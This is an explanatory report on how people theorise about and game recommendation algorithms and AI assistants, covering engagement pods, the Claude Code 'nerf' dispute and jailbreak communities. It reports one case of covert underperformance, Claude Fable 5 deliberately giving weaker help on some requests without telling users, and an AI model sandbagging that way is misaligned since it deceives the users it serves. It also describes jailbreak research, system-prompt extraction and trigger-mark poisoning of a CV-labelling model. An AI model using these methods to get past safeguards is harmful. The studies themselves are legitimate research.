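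This is decent evidence that pod users' accounts grow, but weaker evidence that pods cause the growth. Someone who joins a pod has probably decided to take Instagram seriously, and may have made other changes at the same time, such as buying a better camera. The researchers acknowledge that they had no randomised experiment. They also used software to identify posts that had not gone through a pod, and it missed some that had, so a few comments made as favours will have been counted as spontaneous. Pods could still plausibly cause some growth. *Influencer Cartels* (2024) includes a screenshot in which Instagram suggests a post to someone who doesn't follow its author, with a note that a person they do follow has liked it. Every like from a pod member could therefore put the post in front of that member's followers. The same work shows that pods were still operating on Telegram in March 2024.

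Pods are hard to police because their likes and comments come from real people. Platforms had learned to catch fake accounts that act in step and to block the internet addresses of services that automate likes, but neither method catches a person typing "great shot". Weerasinghe and colleagues trained software to detect pod posts from the timing and wording of their comments, and it worked well by the standards of the field. For pods that trade comments as well as likes, it ranked a pod post as more suspicious than an ordinary post 94% of the time.

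The software caught 87% of pod posts but wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary ones, and a platform would need better accuracy than that. If one Instagram post in a hundred came from a pod, about 16 of every 17 flagged posts would be innocent. The true figure might be better, since the researchers made the test difficult by choosing ordinary posts with similar levels of engagement. Some pods had already made detection harder by requiring comments to be a minimum length or refer to the caption. In *#TeamFollowBack*, Elmas, Randl and Attia (2024) studied communities in 12 countries whose members follow anyone who follows them, and their software also had difficulty finding most of the accounts.

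### Where platforms draw the line

Platforms keep their ranking rules vague partly because they fear that creators will game them. YouTube advises creators to worry about what the audience likes, not about the algorithm. When a tactic spreads anyway, a platform can remove the people who use it or change what it rewards. Facebook, which owns Instagram, took down ten pods in 2018. In 2011 and 2012, when YouTube's algorithm rewarded clicks, a group of women known as the Reply Girls drew millions of views with thumbnails that showed their cleavage. After other users complained of spam, YouTube gave more weight to how long people watched.

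A change like that is hard to test in advance. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) points out that a platform can't easily give half its creators one algorithm and half another, because the two groups compete for the same viewers. Creators also take time to adapt, so a short trial would test the new algorithm on content made for the old one.

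The media scholars Petre, Duffy and Hund found that such rules follow commercial interest. The Reply Girls case doesn't help test this finding, because the change both suited YouTube's advertising business, which benefits from longer viewing, and addressed a real complaint from users. Pods are ambiguous too, because they give creators free reach that Instagram would rather sell as advertising, but also mislead viewers and the brands that pay influencers according to engagement.

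YouTube's treatment of experts is better evidence for Petre, Duffy and Hund's argument. As featured speakers at VidCon, a convention that YouTube sponsors, MatPat and Gielen taught large audiences to shape videos around the algorithm. Their advice produced regular, recognisable videos timed for advertisers' busiest seasons. YouTube evidently doesn't object to people acting on theories about how it ranks videos when the results are good for business.

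Platforms can fairly reply that a well-timed video still has to attract viewers who want it, whereas a pod fakes interest. That distinction is close to this report's definition of gaming, and it justifies treating pods as gaming. It doesn't explain how strictly platforms enforce their rules against pods, or why creators who can afford consultants get help with the rules while others have to guess at them.

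### When making tricks costlier lowers quality

It seems obvious that a platform should make gaming as expensive as possible. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) gives a model in which this can backfire. Creators compete to have one item recommended, and each chooses how much quality (q) and how many gaming tricks (g), such as clickbait, to put into it. In a simple version of the model:

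- the platform scores an item by engagement, q + g, so quality and tricks count equally;
- a viewer gets a benefit of q − g, and refuses any item for which this is below zero;
- the creator pays q + kg, where k is the cost of a unit of tricks and lies between 0 and 1, so tricks are always cheaper than quality;
- being recommended is worth 1 to the creator.

The platform recommends the highest-scoring item that the viewer won't refuse. Tricks raise the score more cheaply than quality does, so creators add them until the viewer is about to leave, which happens when the amount of tricks, g, equals the item's quality, q. If a unit of quality costs 1 and a unit of tricks costs k, the item costs q + kq, or (1 + k)q. A creator who spends s therefore produces an item of quality s/(1 + k).

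Two competing creators each spend a random amount between 0 and 1 at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only their own choice. Someone who spends s then wins with probability s, so their expected winnings equal what they spend, and no other amount does better. The higher spender wins, and the higher amount averages 2/3, so the average quality that viewers see is 2/3 divided by (1 + k).

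| Cost of tricks (k) | Share of spending that goes on quality | Average quality seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 0.35 |

Making tricks harder doesn't deter creators from using them, because they are still the easier way to win. Creators still put in as much effort as winning is worth to them, but more of it goes into tricks and less into quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality falls as a result for any number of creators, provided that all viewers are alike, including in their tolerance for tricks. They suggest that a platform could improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, so that creators waste less effort working it out.

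The result has two limits. Viewers in this version are no worse off when k rises, because tricks decline along with quality and the benefit q − g stays at zero. The proof also covers k only up to 1. Above that point, quality is the easier way to raise the score, so creators would drop the tricks and average quality would return to 0.67. The model is therefore an argument against making tricks only somewhat harder, and a platform that can make them much harder should still do so.

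The result also depends on how much viewers differ in what they will tolerate. If they differ widely, average quality can be close to zero even when tricks take no effort. The model also gives every creator the same k, but gossip presumably makes tricks easier only for the people who hear it, and many of the groups that Bishop describes are closed.

Immorlica and colleagues checked one implication against data. If creators add as many tricks as viewers will accept, better items should contain more tricks. Using a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, they took readers' ratings of a tweet's anger as a measure of tricks and its likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets did have more likes, though the correlation was weak (0.13 in the ranked feed). Likes are a doubtful measure of quality, since people also like an angry tweet because they agree with it, and the survey doesn't show what happens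 when tricks take more or less effort.

### How small a coordinated group can be

A pod tries to raise particular posts. A group can also try to change what a system learns by altering its training data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) calculates how large such a group has to be.

Suppose that a job platform trains software to read CVs and label them with skills. A group agrees to put the same unobtrusive mark in its members' CVs and to attach the same label to them. It succeeds if the software later gives that label to any CV with the mark. For software that draws the best possible conclusions from its data, the success rate is at least

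1 − ((1 − a)/a) × d × r

where a is the group's share of the population, r is the share of ordinary CVs that already contain the mark, and d, which is at most 1, measures how much better some other label fits those CVs. The formula rests on a simple count. Marked CVs from group members make up a share a of all the CVs, and marked CVs from everyone else make up a share (1 − a) × r. If almost nobody else uses the mark, even a tiny group provides nearly all of the software's evidence about it.

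If d is at its maximum of 1 and the mark occurs in one in 1,000 ordinary CVs, a group of about 1% of the population is enough for 90% success. If the mark occurs in one in 10,000, a group of 0.1% is enough.

Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers, training a language model more than 2,000 times. When the group could change both text and labels, it reliably got the model to give the label it wanted by changing fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training CVs, or under 0.5%. When members could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the CVs that already had the target label, or 1% to 5% of all the data. Even then, they could only get the label onto the model's list of skills, and didn't consistently make it the first choice. Better-trained models were easier to steer because they learned the pattern more closely.

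The group controls what happens to items with its mark but has little effect on the rest. This works only if the platform trains on the members' data without noticing the mark. Few creators can set the labels themselves, so the text-only figures are probably the better guide to what a group could do in practice.

A group also has to attract members, even though people who stay out may share in what it achieves. Hardt and colleagues show that joining is worthwhile only when the group's success exceeds c/(1 − f), where c is what a person gives up by joining and f is the fraction of the benefit that outsiders get. If c is 0.1 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, success has to exceed 0.5 before anyone has a selfish reason to join. Above that level the group sustains itself, but to reach it, some people have to join before it is in their own interest. Pods avoid most of the problem because a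 bot counts likes and a person who gives none gets none.

Fans often do this work unpaid. *Sync or Sink* (2025), which extends the theory to noisy conditions and several groups, cites research on how millions of fans build a shared understanding of algorithms and organise around it. It also cites a 2021 news story about Taylor Swift fans who traded tips for making the old recording of the album *Fearless* disappear when the new one came out. Large groups can also have problems, such as the power struggles among Chinese social media users with conflicting theories of the ranking. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds a similar effect in theory, where the result of several groups acting at once depends on both their sizes and how well their aims agree.

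### Regularities that other systems could test

Several patterns in this research don't depend on there being a feed, so researchers could look for them in other systems, language models included.

1. People talk more about a system after unexplained changes in their own results. Someone with a dated list of the operator's changes could check whether discussion rises after the unannounced ones too. If it rises only after announcements, users are reacting to news and not detecting anything.

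2. A few groups account for most of the activity. Fewer than 6% of the pods produced more than half of the posts. The same should be true of groups that share tactics for another system, and an even spread would count against it.

3. Tactics that improve with numbers circulate openly, and tactics that lose value when others use them stay in closed groups. Pods need members and are easy to find, while vloggers, who compete for viewers, restrict entry. This rests on little more than those two cases. A fair test would record where each of many tactics first appeared and how long it took to reach an open site.

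4. People who sell advice, and who need the operator's goodwill, recommend much of what the operator recommends. Their advice should overlap with official guidance more than free advice from peers does, and more than advice from sellers who don't depend on the operator.

5. Countermeasures drive people towards tactics that look more like ordinary use. On Instagram, automated likes gave way to likes from real people, and then some pods began to require comments about the actual photo. If the pattern is general, software trained to detect one generation of tactics should do worse on the next, even when both work equally well.

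6. A small group can steer a system that learns from its users if the group's signal is rare among everyone else. Researchers can test this directly by varying the size of the group and the rarity of the signal. The prediction doesn't apply to a system that never trains on what its users do.

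## What users believe about AI assistants and how they test it

Someone with a theory about ChatGPT can ask a question, change a word and ask again within a minute, while a YouTube creator can test a theory only about once per video. Despite this faster testing, users of AI assistants often don't discover their mistakes much sooner than creators do, because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time and few people ask often enough to tell a real effect from luck.

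### What people think happens inside a chatbot

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to find out how laypeople explain chatbots. Participants had theories about where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what it is like and what they could expect from it. They pieced these together from terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", their own conversations with chatbots and comparisons with familiar objects. The theories shaped how they used chatbots.

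Some familiar comparisons mislead people. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites research showing that users confuse generating text with searching for it. Someone who makes this mistake will probably type keywords and assume a document somewhere contains the answer.

People also misjudge what a chatbot remembers. Some think it remembers everything they tell it, so they correct it once and expect the correction to hold next week. Others think it remembers nothing and may type things they wouldn't want a company to keep. A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, but the product built on it may store notes or logs.

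Lin also lists the misconception that safety training works like a removable filter over a neutral model. Safety training changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge, so there is no untouched model underneath. People who believe in the filter have a reason to try prompts meant to remove it. Lin adds that experts hold folk theories too.

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what people type to ChatGPT, rather than what they say about chatbots in focus groups. It uses a year of complete chat histories from 36 American undergraduates, 10,536 messages in all. The histories date from 2024 or earlier, when ChatGPT made more mistakes than it does now. The researchers were especially interested in "repair", meaning what students did after a bad answer.

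Many students had learned that vague questions get vague answers, so they added constraints or pasted in the exact error message. Some told ChatGPT that it had "forgotten" something, then rephrased the question or started a new chat. Others became more polite after a mistake, as if that would get it working again. One student who got several wrong answers to a logic quiz patiently asked again and assured ChatGPT that there was no issue.

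A few students instead gave orders, such as "i said its A, so say that". Ammari and colleagues infer from this that students believed the model was "holding out" and would give the right answer under social pressure. The messages don't establish that, because the student may just have been annoyed. People also say "you forgot" to each other without having any theory of how memory works.

The belief that pressure works has some basis. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary persuasion techniques still made three recent models more compliant. But a model that gives in was not necessarily withholding anything. If a student insists on answer A and ChatGPT agrees, the student sees the same reply whether A is right or wrong, so the belief looks confirmed either way.

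The students paid close attention to ChatGPT's answers but showed almost no interest in the system itself. Nobody in the sample asked which version they were using, whether it could browse the web or whether it stored what they typed. In two conversations, students pasted in a jailbreak already in circulation, and ChatGPT refused both times. People can evidently pick up an exploit without a theory of why it should work.

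### Money, threats and manners

Communities pass on ordinary prompts in much the same way. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 122,506 Reddit posts about AI from 80 creative communities, written between April 2022 and February 2025. Members mostly discussed how to get work done, often by posting whole prompts for others to use, and paid less attention to how the systems worked. Discussion of what AI could do surged only around high-profile events, such as the release of a new model. The researchers looked for surges around publicly known events, so the study can't show whether people also reacted to unannounced changes.

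A shared prompt doesn't show which of its words mattered. In March 2023, the programmer who blogs as minimaxir (2024) found by accident that a chatbot followed a long list of rules better when the system prompt threatened it with death. In a later demonstration, the model behaved consistently only after minimaxir offered it a cash tip. Readers on Hacker News argued about the demonstration, and one objected that nobody could measure whether tipping works.

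Researchers can measure whether a prompting tip works by asking a model many questions with known answers, repeating each one many times with and without the tip. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) did this for politeness in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, the first of the Prompting Science Reports from the Wharton business school. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, 100 times in each wording. One wording began with "Please" and another with "I order you".

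On individual questions, the choice between the two changed GPT-4o's success rate by up to 60 percentage points. But "please" helped with some questions and hurt with others, and the differences balanced out over the full set. Telling the model how to format its answer was more useful, since scores fell without that instruction. In the third report in the series, neither threats nor offers of money had a significant effect on overall scores.

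Other studies of politeness contradict each other. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, wrote 50 questions in five tones and gave them to ChatGPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports that rudeness rarely helps. On philosophy questions, a GPT model did 3.1 points better with neutral prompts than with very rude ones, and 2.2 points better than with very polite ones. Very rude prompts also lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 3.2 points in philosophy and 1.9 in law, while Gemini's accuracy was comparatively stable.

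The Wharton result suggests how both studies could be right about their own questions. A gap of four points on 50 questions is two extra correct answers. If tone typically moves the success rate on a single question up or down by about 15 points, the average over 50 questions will typically be off by about two points just because of which questions the researchers picked. Repeating the same 50 questions more times doesn't reduce that error.

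Polite prompts may lower the bill. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports that impolite prompts draw longer answers. Business customers usually pay by the amount of text. The paper estimates that switching from all-polite to all-impolite prompts would bring in an extra $369,000 a day.

Another common tip is to tell the assistant that it is an expert in the relevant field. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compares this with asking the plain question in six fields. One way of assigning the expert role scored best in medicine (4.46 against 4.39) and psychology (4.45 against 4.39). The plain question scored best in finance, law, science and technology, and gave the clearest answers in all six fields. The expert roles added depth, so the tip might suit users who care more about depth than clarity.

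### Why useless tips survive

Suppose an assistant has a 60% chance of answering a certain kind of question correctly each time it is asked, whether or not the user offers it money. If 1,000 users get a wrong answer and ask again with an offer of money, about 600 will get a correct answer, so the offer will seem to have worked. Those users have more reason to post about it than the other 400.

More careful users can also be misled by chance. Someone who tries five questions with a useless tip and five without it will get more right answers with the tip 37% of the time. To detect a real improvement in accuracy from 80.8% to 84.8%, the gap that Dobariya and Kumar reported, a tester needs about 1,400 answers with the tip and as many without it by the usual statistical standards, and hardly anyone collects that many before posting on Reddit.

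Some tips also survive because they worked for the person who shared them. A user who runs the same prompt every morning might find that "please" makes it much more reliable, and such effects do appear in the Wharton figures. Recommending the tip to people with other prompts is a mistake, because it is about as likely to make their results worse as better. Tips can also persist after the model they were discovered on is replaced, as folk theories about feeds do when they take no effort to act on.

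### The winter break theory

In December 2023 users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Some said it had been refusing to complete tasks since Thanksgiving, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change was not intentional. Some users suspected that the model had learned from human writing that people slow down in December, and was doing the same because it had access to the date.

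Rob Lynch, a developer whom Willison quotes, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 954 times through the API. The system prompt said it was May in half the runs and December in the other half. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, about 5% fewer. If the month made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in four million tries.

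Lynch's test was far better than the usual anecdote, because it changed only one thing and used hundreds of answers. It still didn't confirm the "winter break" hypothesis. Small changes in wording can affect a model for no obvious reason, so answers to prompts that said "May" and "October" might also have differed by 5%. Testing all 12 months on several tasks would have been more convincing.

Another researcher, Ian Arawjo, tried to reproduce the result and found no statistically significant difference. That doesn't settle the matter either, because the effect is small compared with the ordinary variation between answers. By Lynch's figures, a December answer would be shorter than a May answer only about 59% of the time. A replication needs roughly 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Even if the effect was real, few people would notice a 5% shorter answer,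 so the theory never explained the refusals users complained about.

### The case that Claude Code had been "nerfed"

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 began similarly, but users kept much better records. Many suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude, or "nerfed" it, a term from video games.

In early April, an account named StellarAccident filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's page on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. The issue said that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering" and included Ben Vanik's analysis of the session logs. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* explains that a LinkedIn post connected the account to AMD's Stella Laurenzo.

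Vanik wanted to know how much the model was reasoning, but from early March the logs no longer contained the reasoning text. They still contained a signature, a string of characters, for each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks where both the text and the signature were visible, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971, so Vanik used the signatures to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning. The method works only if Anthropic didn't change the signatures when it hid the text, which outsiders couldn't check.

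In the logs, 6.2% of Claude's edits up to February 12 were to files it hadn't recently read. After March 8, the share was 33.7%. Over the same periods, Vanik's interruptions of Claude rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

Other figures in the analysis are weaker. A script that caught Claude using phrases like "good stopping point" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But Vanik had added each phrase in response to an incident, so the script probably didn't exist during the earlier period. The number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the following week, before any of the changes that Anthropic or its critics later blamed. The ratio evidently depends a lot on the work at hand. Claude wrote the report, and the categories of caught phrases in it add up to 149, not 173.

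On Hacker News, the head of Claude Code, posting as bcherny, thanked Vanik for the analysis but disputed its main conclusion. Cherny called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users. When a commenter replied that Claude rushed its work even at high effort, Cherny asked for a bug report with an identifier so the team could check whether this was a fault or normal variation. Another user posted several identifiers. Some readers took a later comment by Cherny as an admission that the model was giving itself too little time to think.

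Commenters in the thread proposed many other causes. For example, Anthropic might have gained more subscribers than its computers could serve, added hidden instructions telling Claude to finish early, or made the current model worse so that the next one would look better. One sceptic said that people had made such complaints since GPT-4 and never produced evidence, even though their old conversations were still in their chat histories.

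One user read the list of phrases in Vanik's script and was relieved to find that Claude had been telling other people to stop for the night too. Comparing notes has that benefit, but people who read such a list also learn what to notice. Another user recommended settings that combined maximum effort with a fixed amount of reasoning. Someone else checked the documentation and replied that the fixed amount seemed to override the effort setting. That correction came within a few messages, though neither person had measured what the settings did.

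Other users examined the program itself. *Reading the Claude Code Hidden Problem Analysis* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) describes a community project that listed 11 bugs in the part of Claude Code that runs on the user's computer, nine of them still unfixed after six releases. The project also worked out how Anthropic's usage limits operated from the data exchanged between the program and Anthropic. This approach was more likely to find a cause than comparing answers, because the faults Anthropic later confirmed were in the product around the model.

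In a viral post around April 13, BridgeMind, which runs a coding benchmark, claimed to have proved that Claude Opus 4.6 had been nerfed. It reported that the model had dropped from second to tenth place on its hallucination test, with accuracy down 15 points in a week. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft found a flaw in the comparison, because the earlier score came from six tasks and the new one from 30. On the six tasks that both tests included, the model's score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop came from a single fabricated answer.

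A day later Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company had suffered outages and tightened its limits at peak hours. A spokesperson denied that it degraded its models to cope with demand, and Anthropic declined to answer Nolan's specific questions on the record. By then Anthropic had already restored the higher effort setting and fixed the caching bug, but it did not publish its full explanation until April 23.

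### What the users had right

Claude Code had got worse, and Anthropic traced the reports to the three changes described earlier: the lower default effort, the caching bug and the 25-word limit. Anthropic believes the caching bug also explains a complaint that had seemed unrelated, that some users were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic normally keeps a processed copy of a session so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at every turn. The bug kept removing parts of the text, so the copy no longer matched and the program had to start over.

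The post-mortem does not support the idea that Anthropic secretly weakened the model. The company said it never intentionally degrades its models, and nobody produced good evidence that it had swapped in a weaker one or limited reasoning when demand was high.

However, Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately. Its own tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, and it accepted this in exchange for speed. Users who said that Anthropic had knowingly made the product less capable were therefore partly right, although it had told them about the setting and they could change it. Their theories about the motive are harder to judge, because less reasoning shortens waits, reduces customers' token use and lowers Anthropic's computing costs, and any of these could explain the decision.

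The post-mortem also leaves much of Vanik's evidence unexplained. Vanik, who posted in the thread as noxa, said the shallow reasoning occurred with effort set to maximum and the model's control over its own reasoning switched off. If so, the lower default would not have affected those sessions. The caching bug began only a week before the logs end, and the 25-word limit came two weeks after they end. The settings are also evidence against the self-adjusting model of February 9 as the cause, unless Vanik changed them only after the decline began. The best-documented complaint may have had a cause that nobody has identified, or Vanik's work may have changed more than the analysis allowed for.

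Anthropic had started investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Meanwhile, its public replies were mostly about settings. Fortune (2026) reported that users complained of feeling "gaslit", much like the Instagram influencers in Cotter's study of black box gaslighting. Cherny's replies were incomplete because the caching bug was active and the company hadn't yet explained it.

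### Reading the system prompt

The commenters who suspected hidden instructions were partly right, although the instruction that caused the problem was added only later. Users can sometimes check such suspicions, because people regularly get assistants to reveal their system prompts and post the text online. Others then compare it with earlier versions to see what the company has changed. In February 2025, users of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior engineer at xAI confirmed that a colleague had added it, and the company removed it.

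An extracted prompt may be wrong, because a model can make up plausible instructions. Users can check by extracting the text again in fresh conversations and from different accounts, since an invented prompt will usually vary and a real one should come back almost word for word. Matching text could also be an older prompt that the model learned from the web, so a recent date or a newly added feature in the text is better evidence. When a program runs on their own computer, users may be able to record what it sends, as the Claude Code project did to study usage limits.

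Even a perfect copy doesn't show what each line does. Anyone who read the 25-word limit could have guessed that it made Claude terser, but not that it also hurt coding. Outsiders with API access can test for such effects by running the same tasks with and without a suspicious line, as Lynch essentially did with the date. They would need a lot of tasks to detect a drop as small as the one Anthropic found.

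Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic has done so for its Claude chat apps since 2024. xAI began in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change made Grok bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. It said it wanted to strengthen users' trust. Keeping a prompt secret also does little good once users can extract it, and an official copy makes false versions easier to dismiss. But publishing gives competitors a finished prompt and may help people look for loopholes.

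A published prompt describes only part of the product. On June 9, 2026, less than seven weeks after saying that it never intentionally degraded its models, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden limit on some requests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the model would give deliberately weaker help with building frontier AI systems, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. Users would have struggled to find the limit by comparing answers, because an occasional weak answer is normal. They learned of it from a paragraph in the 319-page safety document released with the model. AI researchers and developers protested within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make the limit visible.

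## Who takes part in jailbreak communities and how their prompts spread

Other people wrote the jailbreaks that undergraduates pasted into ChatGPT, and many more people try to get past a refusal than publish a prompt for doing so. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in the summer of 2024 and surveyed 906 who used an assistant at least once a week. About 28% of those who answered the question had tried to get an assistant to produce something it had refused. Most of the rest had never been refused, and roughly two-thirds of the people who had been refused tried to get round it. Weekly users made up 36% of the adults screened, so about one British adult in ten had tried this by mid-2024.

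That figure depends on a broad definition of jailbreaking. Grosse and Ebert counted any attempt to get an answer after a refusal, including rephrasing an innocent question. One respondent wanted a gory scene for a book they were writing, and another felt that the assistant had misread a harmless request. The three main reasons, given about equally often, were entertainment, exploring the assistant's limits and wanting particular information. Around a third of the men and a sixth of the women had tried it. People who rated their own knowledge of chatbots highly were also more likely to have tried, but no trait predicted jailbreaking once the researchers considered them all together.

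### The people who publish jailbreaks

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were getting language models to misbehave and posting the results. They did the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others, and stopped when further interviews added little new information.

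The participants included engineers, professors, students, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Their education ranged from high school to doctorates. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve women and other non-male practitioners, but only four agreed to talk.

Recruiting participants through introductions works well for a small group whose members know each other, and one participant thought the whole scene was "at most like a dozen people on Twitter". But it misses people who keep their jailbreaks to themselves.

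Most participants took part in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described starting with an idle question and getting absorbed for an hour or two in something they hadn't meant to try. Others were worried about the technology and wanted the public to see how easily its safeguards failed. A few already tested models for a living or hoped to be hired to do so. Many also cared about getting attention on social media.

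None of the interviewees said they wanted to cause harm. Inie and colleagues call the activity "red teaming", after military exercises in which one side plays the enemy, and define it as done without malice. That definition excludes anyone who shares jailbreaks to hurt someone, so the finding partly follows from it. The researchers also acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. One interviewee, who knew the activity from the inside but was probably not sceptical of it, later helped them analyse the transcripts.

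### Credit, teamwork and alchemy

Participants were careful not to take credit for other people's prompts. One, who had published a collection of jailbreaks, worried that the interviewers had misunderstood, because most of the examples came from others and the post credited each one's creator. This norm makes sense among people who are mostly unpaid and receive few rewards besides recognition.

Inie and colleagues describe the work as a team effort, although few participants belonged to a formal team. Someone would post an odd result, and others would adapt the idea and post their own versions. One participant compared this to improvised comedy. Professionals relied on these exchanges too. A company tester said their group had started with a methodical academic framework, then gone "back to square one" and done what people on Twitter had been doing for months. Testers from different companies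 also shared an invitation-only Slack group.

Most participants had no system for saving their prompts or the answers, though many felt they should. The community's knowledge was scattered across screenshots, blog posts and private notes. This made it hard to build on earlier work, because companies kept changing the models and a prompt that worked one day might fail the next. A screenshot of a successful jailbreak is little help in judging whether the prompt still works unless it includes the date and the name of the model.

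Participants also had no agreed name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, while others suggested scrying, alchemy or spellcasting. One objected to the word "toolbox" because people usually know what a tool does, and compared their techniques to a "pile of powders and potions" with unknown contents. The same participant thought that talking about magic kept people honest by reminding them that they didn't understand what they were doing. Inie and colleagues call this the alchemist mindset. It differs from most of the folk theories described earlier because these users could often say what would happen without claiming to know why. It also differs from the confidence of the experts who sold advice about YouTube.

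### Expertise and imitation

If nobody knows why jailbreaks work, expertise may consist largely of remembering which ones have worked before. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, found some support for this in an experiment with 92 people recruited through social media and word of mouth. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed the 46 who chose 5 or below as novices and the other 46 as experts. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to help write a believable fake news story. They had unlimited attempts, but they saw no examples and could not talk to one another.

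Most novices (39 of 46) began by asking for the story directly, and the model refused every time. Only 11 of the 46 experts tried this. Most experts (41) imitated jailbreaks already in circulation, often reusing the same wording. Yu and colleagues report this share as 95.3%, but 41 of 46 is 89%.

The novices wrote more varied prompts, possibly because they had fewer examples in mind. Some came up with an approach that the researchers had not identified in their collection of 448 published jailbreaks, and everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

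The experts still tended to succeed more often and get more detailed answers, while some novices failed at every attempt. This could mean that the published jailbreaks were good, or that people who rate themselves highly are more skilled or more persistent. An experiment that gave half the novices published prompts could separate these explanations. Yu and colleagues instead let half of each group use ChatGPT while writing their prompts, which made no statistically significant difference.

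Learning from a community therefore seems to help people succeed, but it may also narrow what they try. If so, communities need newcomers for new ideas. One task and one model are limited evidence for this, though the prompts people post online do contain a lot of copying.

### Families of similar prompts

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this copying in 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites that collect prompts. The researchers identified 1,405 of them (9.3%) as jailbreaks, mainly from the tags users had given them. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

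The 9.3% doesn't measure how common jailbreaks are among shared prompts in general, because one of the Reddit forums existed only for sharing jailbreaks, and the researchers had looked for Discord servers with channels that collected prompts, "particularly jailbreak prompts".

To find related jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of the 1,405 prompts, a total of 986,310 comparisons. They used Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked two prompts if their score was above 0.5. They then used a standard algorithm to divide this network into groups with many strong links inside them and few links between them.

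The result was 131 groups of prompts. The paper calls them "jailbreak communities", but "families" is clearer because the members are prompts rather than people. One person can contribute to several families, and two people who have never spoken can contribute to the same one. Because the method compares spelling rather than meaning, a completely reworded jailbreak would probably end up in a different family from the original.

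About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families involved two accounts, appeared on two sources and lasted 42 days. The larger ones involved 24 accounts and seven sources, and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the jailbreaks that work and let the others disappear. That is plausible, but these averages are weak evidence for it, because a family of two prompts can't appear on seven sources however well it works. A better test would measure how well each prompt worked when it first appeared and how far it then spread.

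### Occasional and persistent contributors

Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts of any kind, 803 shared at least one jailbreak. Most of these (632, or 79%) did so only once. If each of the 632 posted a single prompt that one time, together they supplied about 45% of all the jailbreaks.

At the other extreme, 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They made up 3.5% of the accounts but posted about 18% of the jailbreaks, an average of nine each. The most productive one shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models. There may have been more such people, because someone who used different names on Reddit and Discord would count as two less active accounts.

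Only a small minority of those interested in jailbreaks contributed even occasionally. The Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaks had about 13,500 members, but the jailbreaks that the researchers collected there came from 183 accounts. Some other members took part through comments, which often discussed whether a prompt worked. People who never wrote a jailbreak could still help the community by reporting that one had failed.

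### From Reddit and Discord to websites

Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-collecting websites last, an average of 23 days later. The first prompt in the most widely spread family appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants began appearing in other forums and on Discord about a month later.

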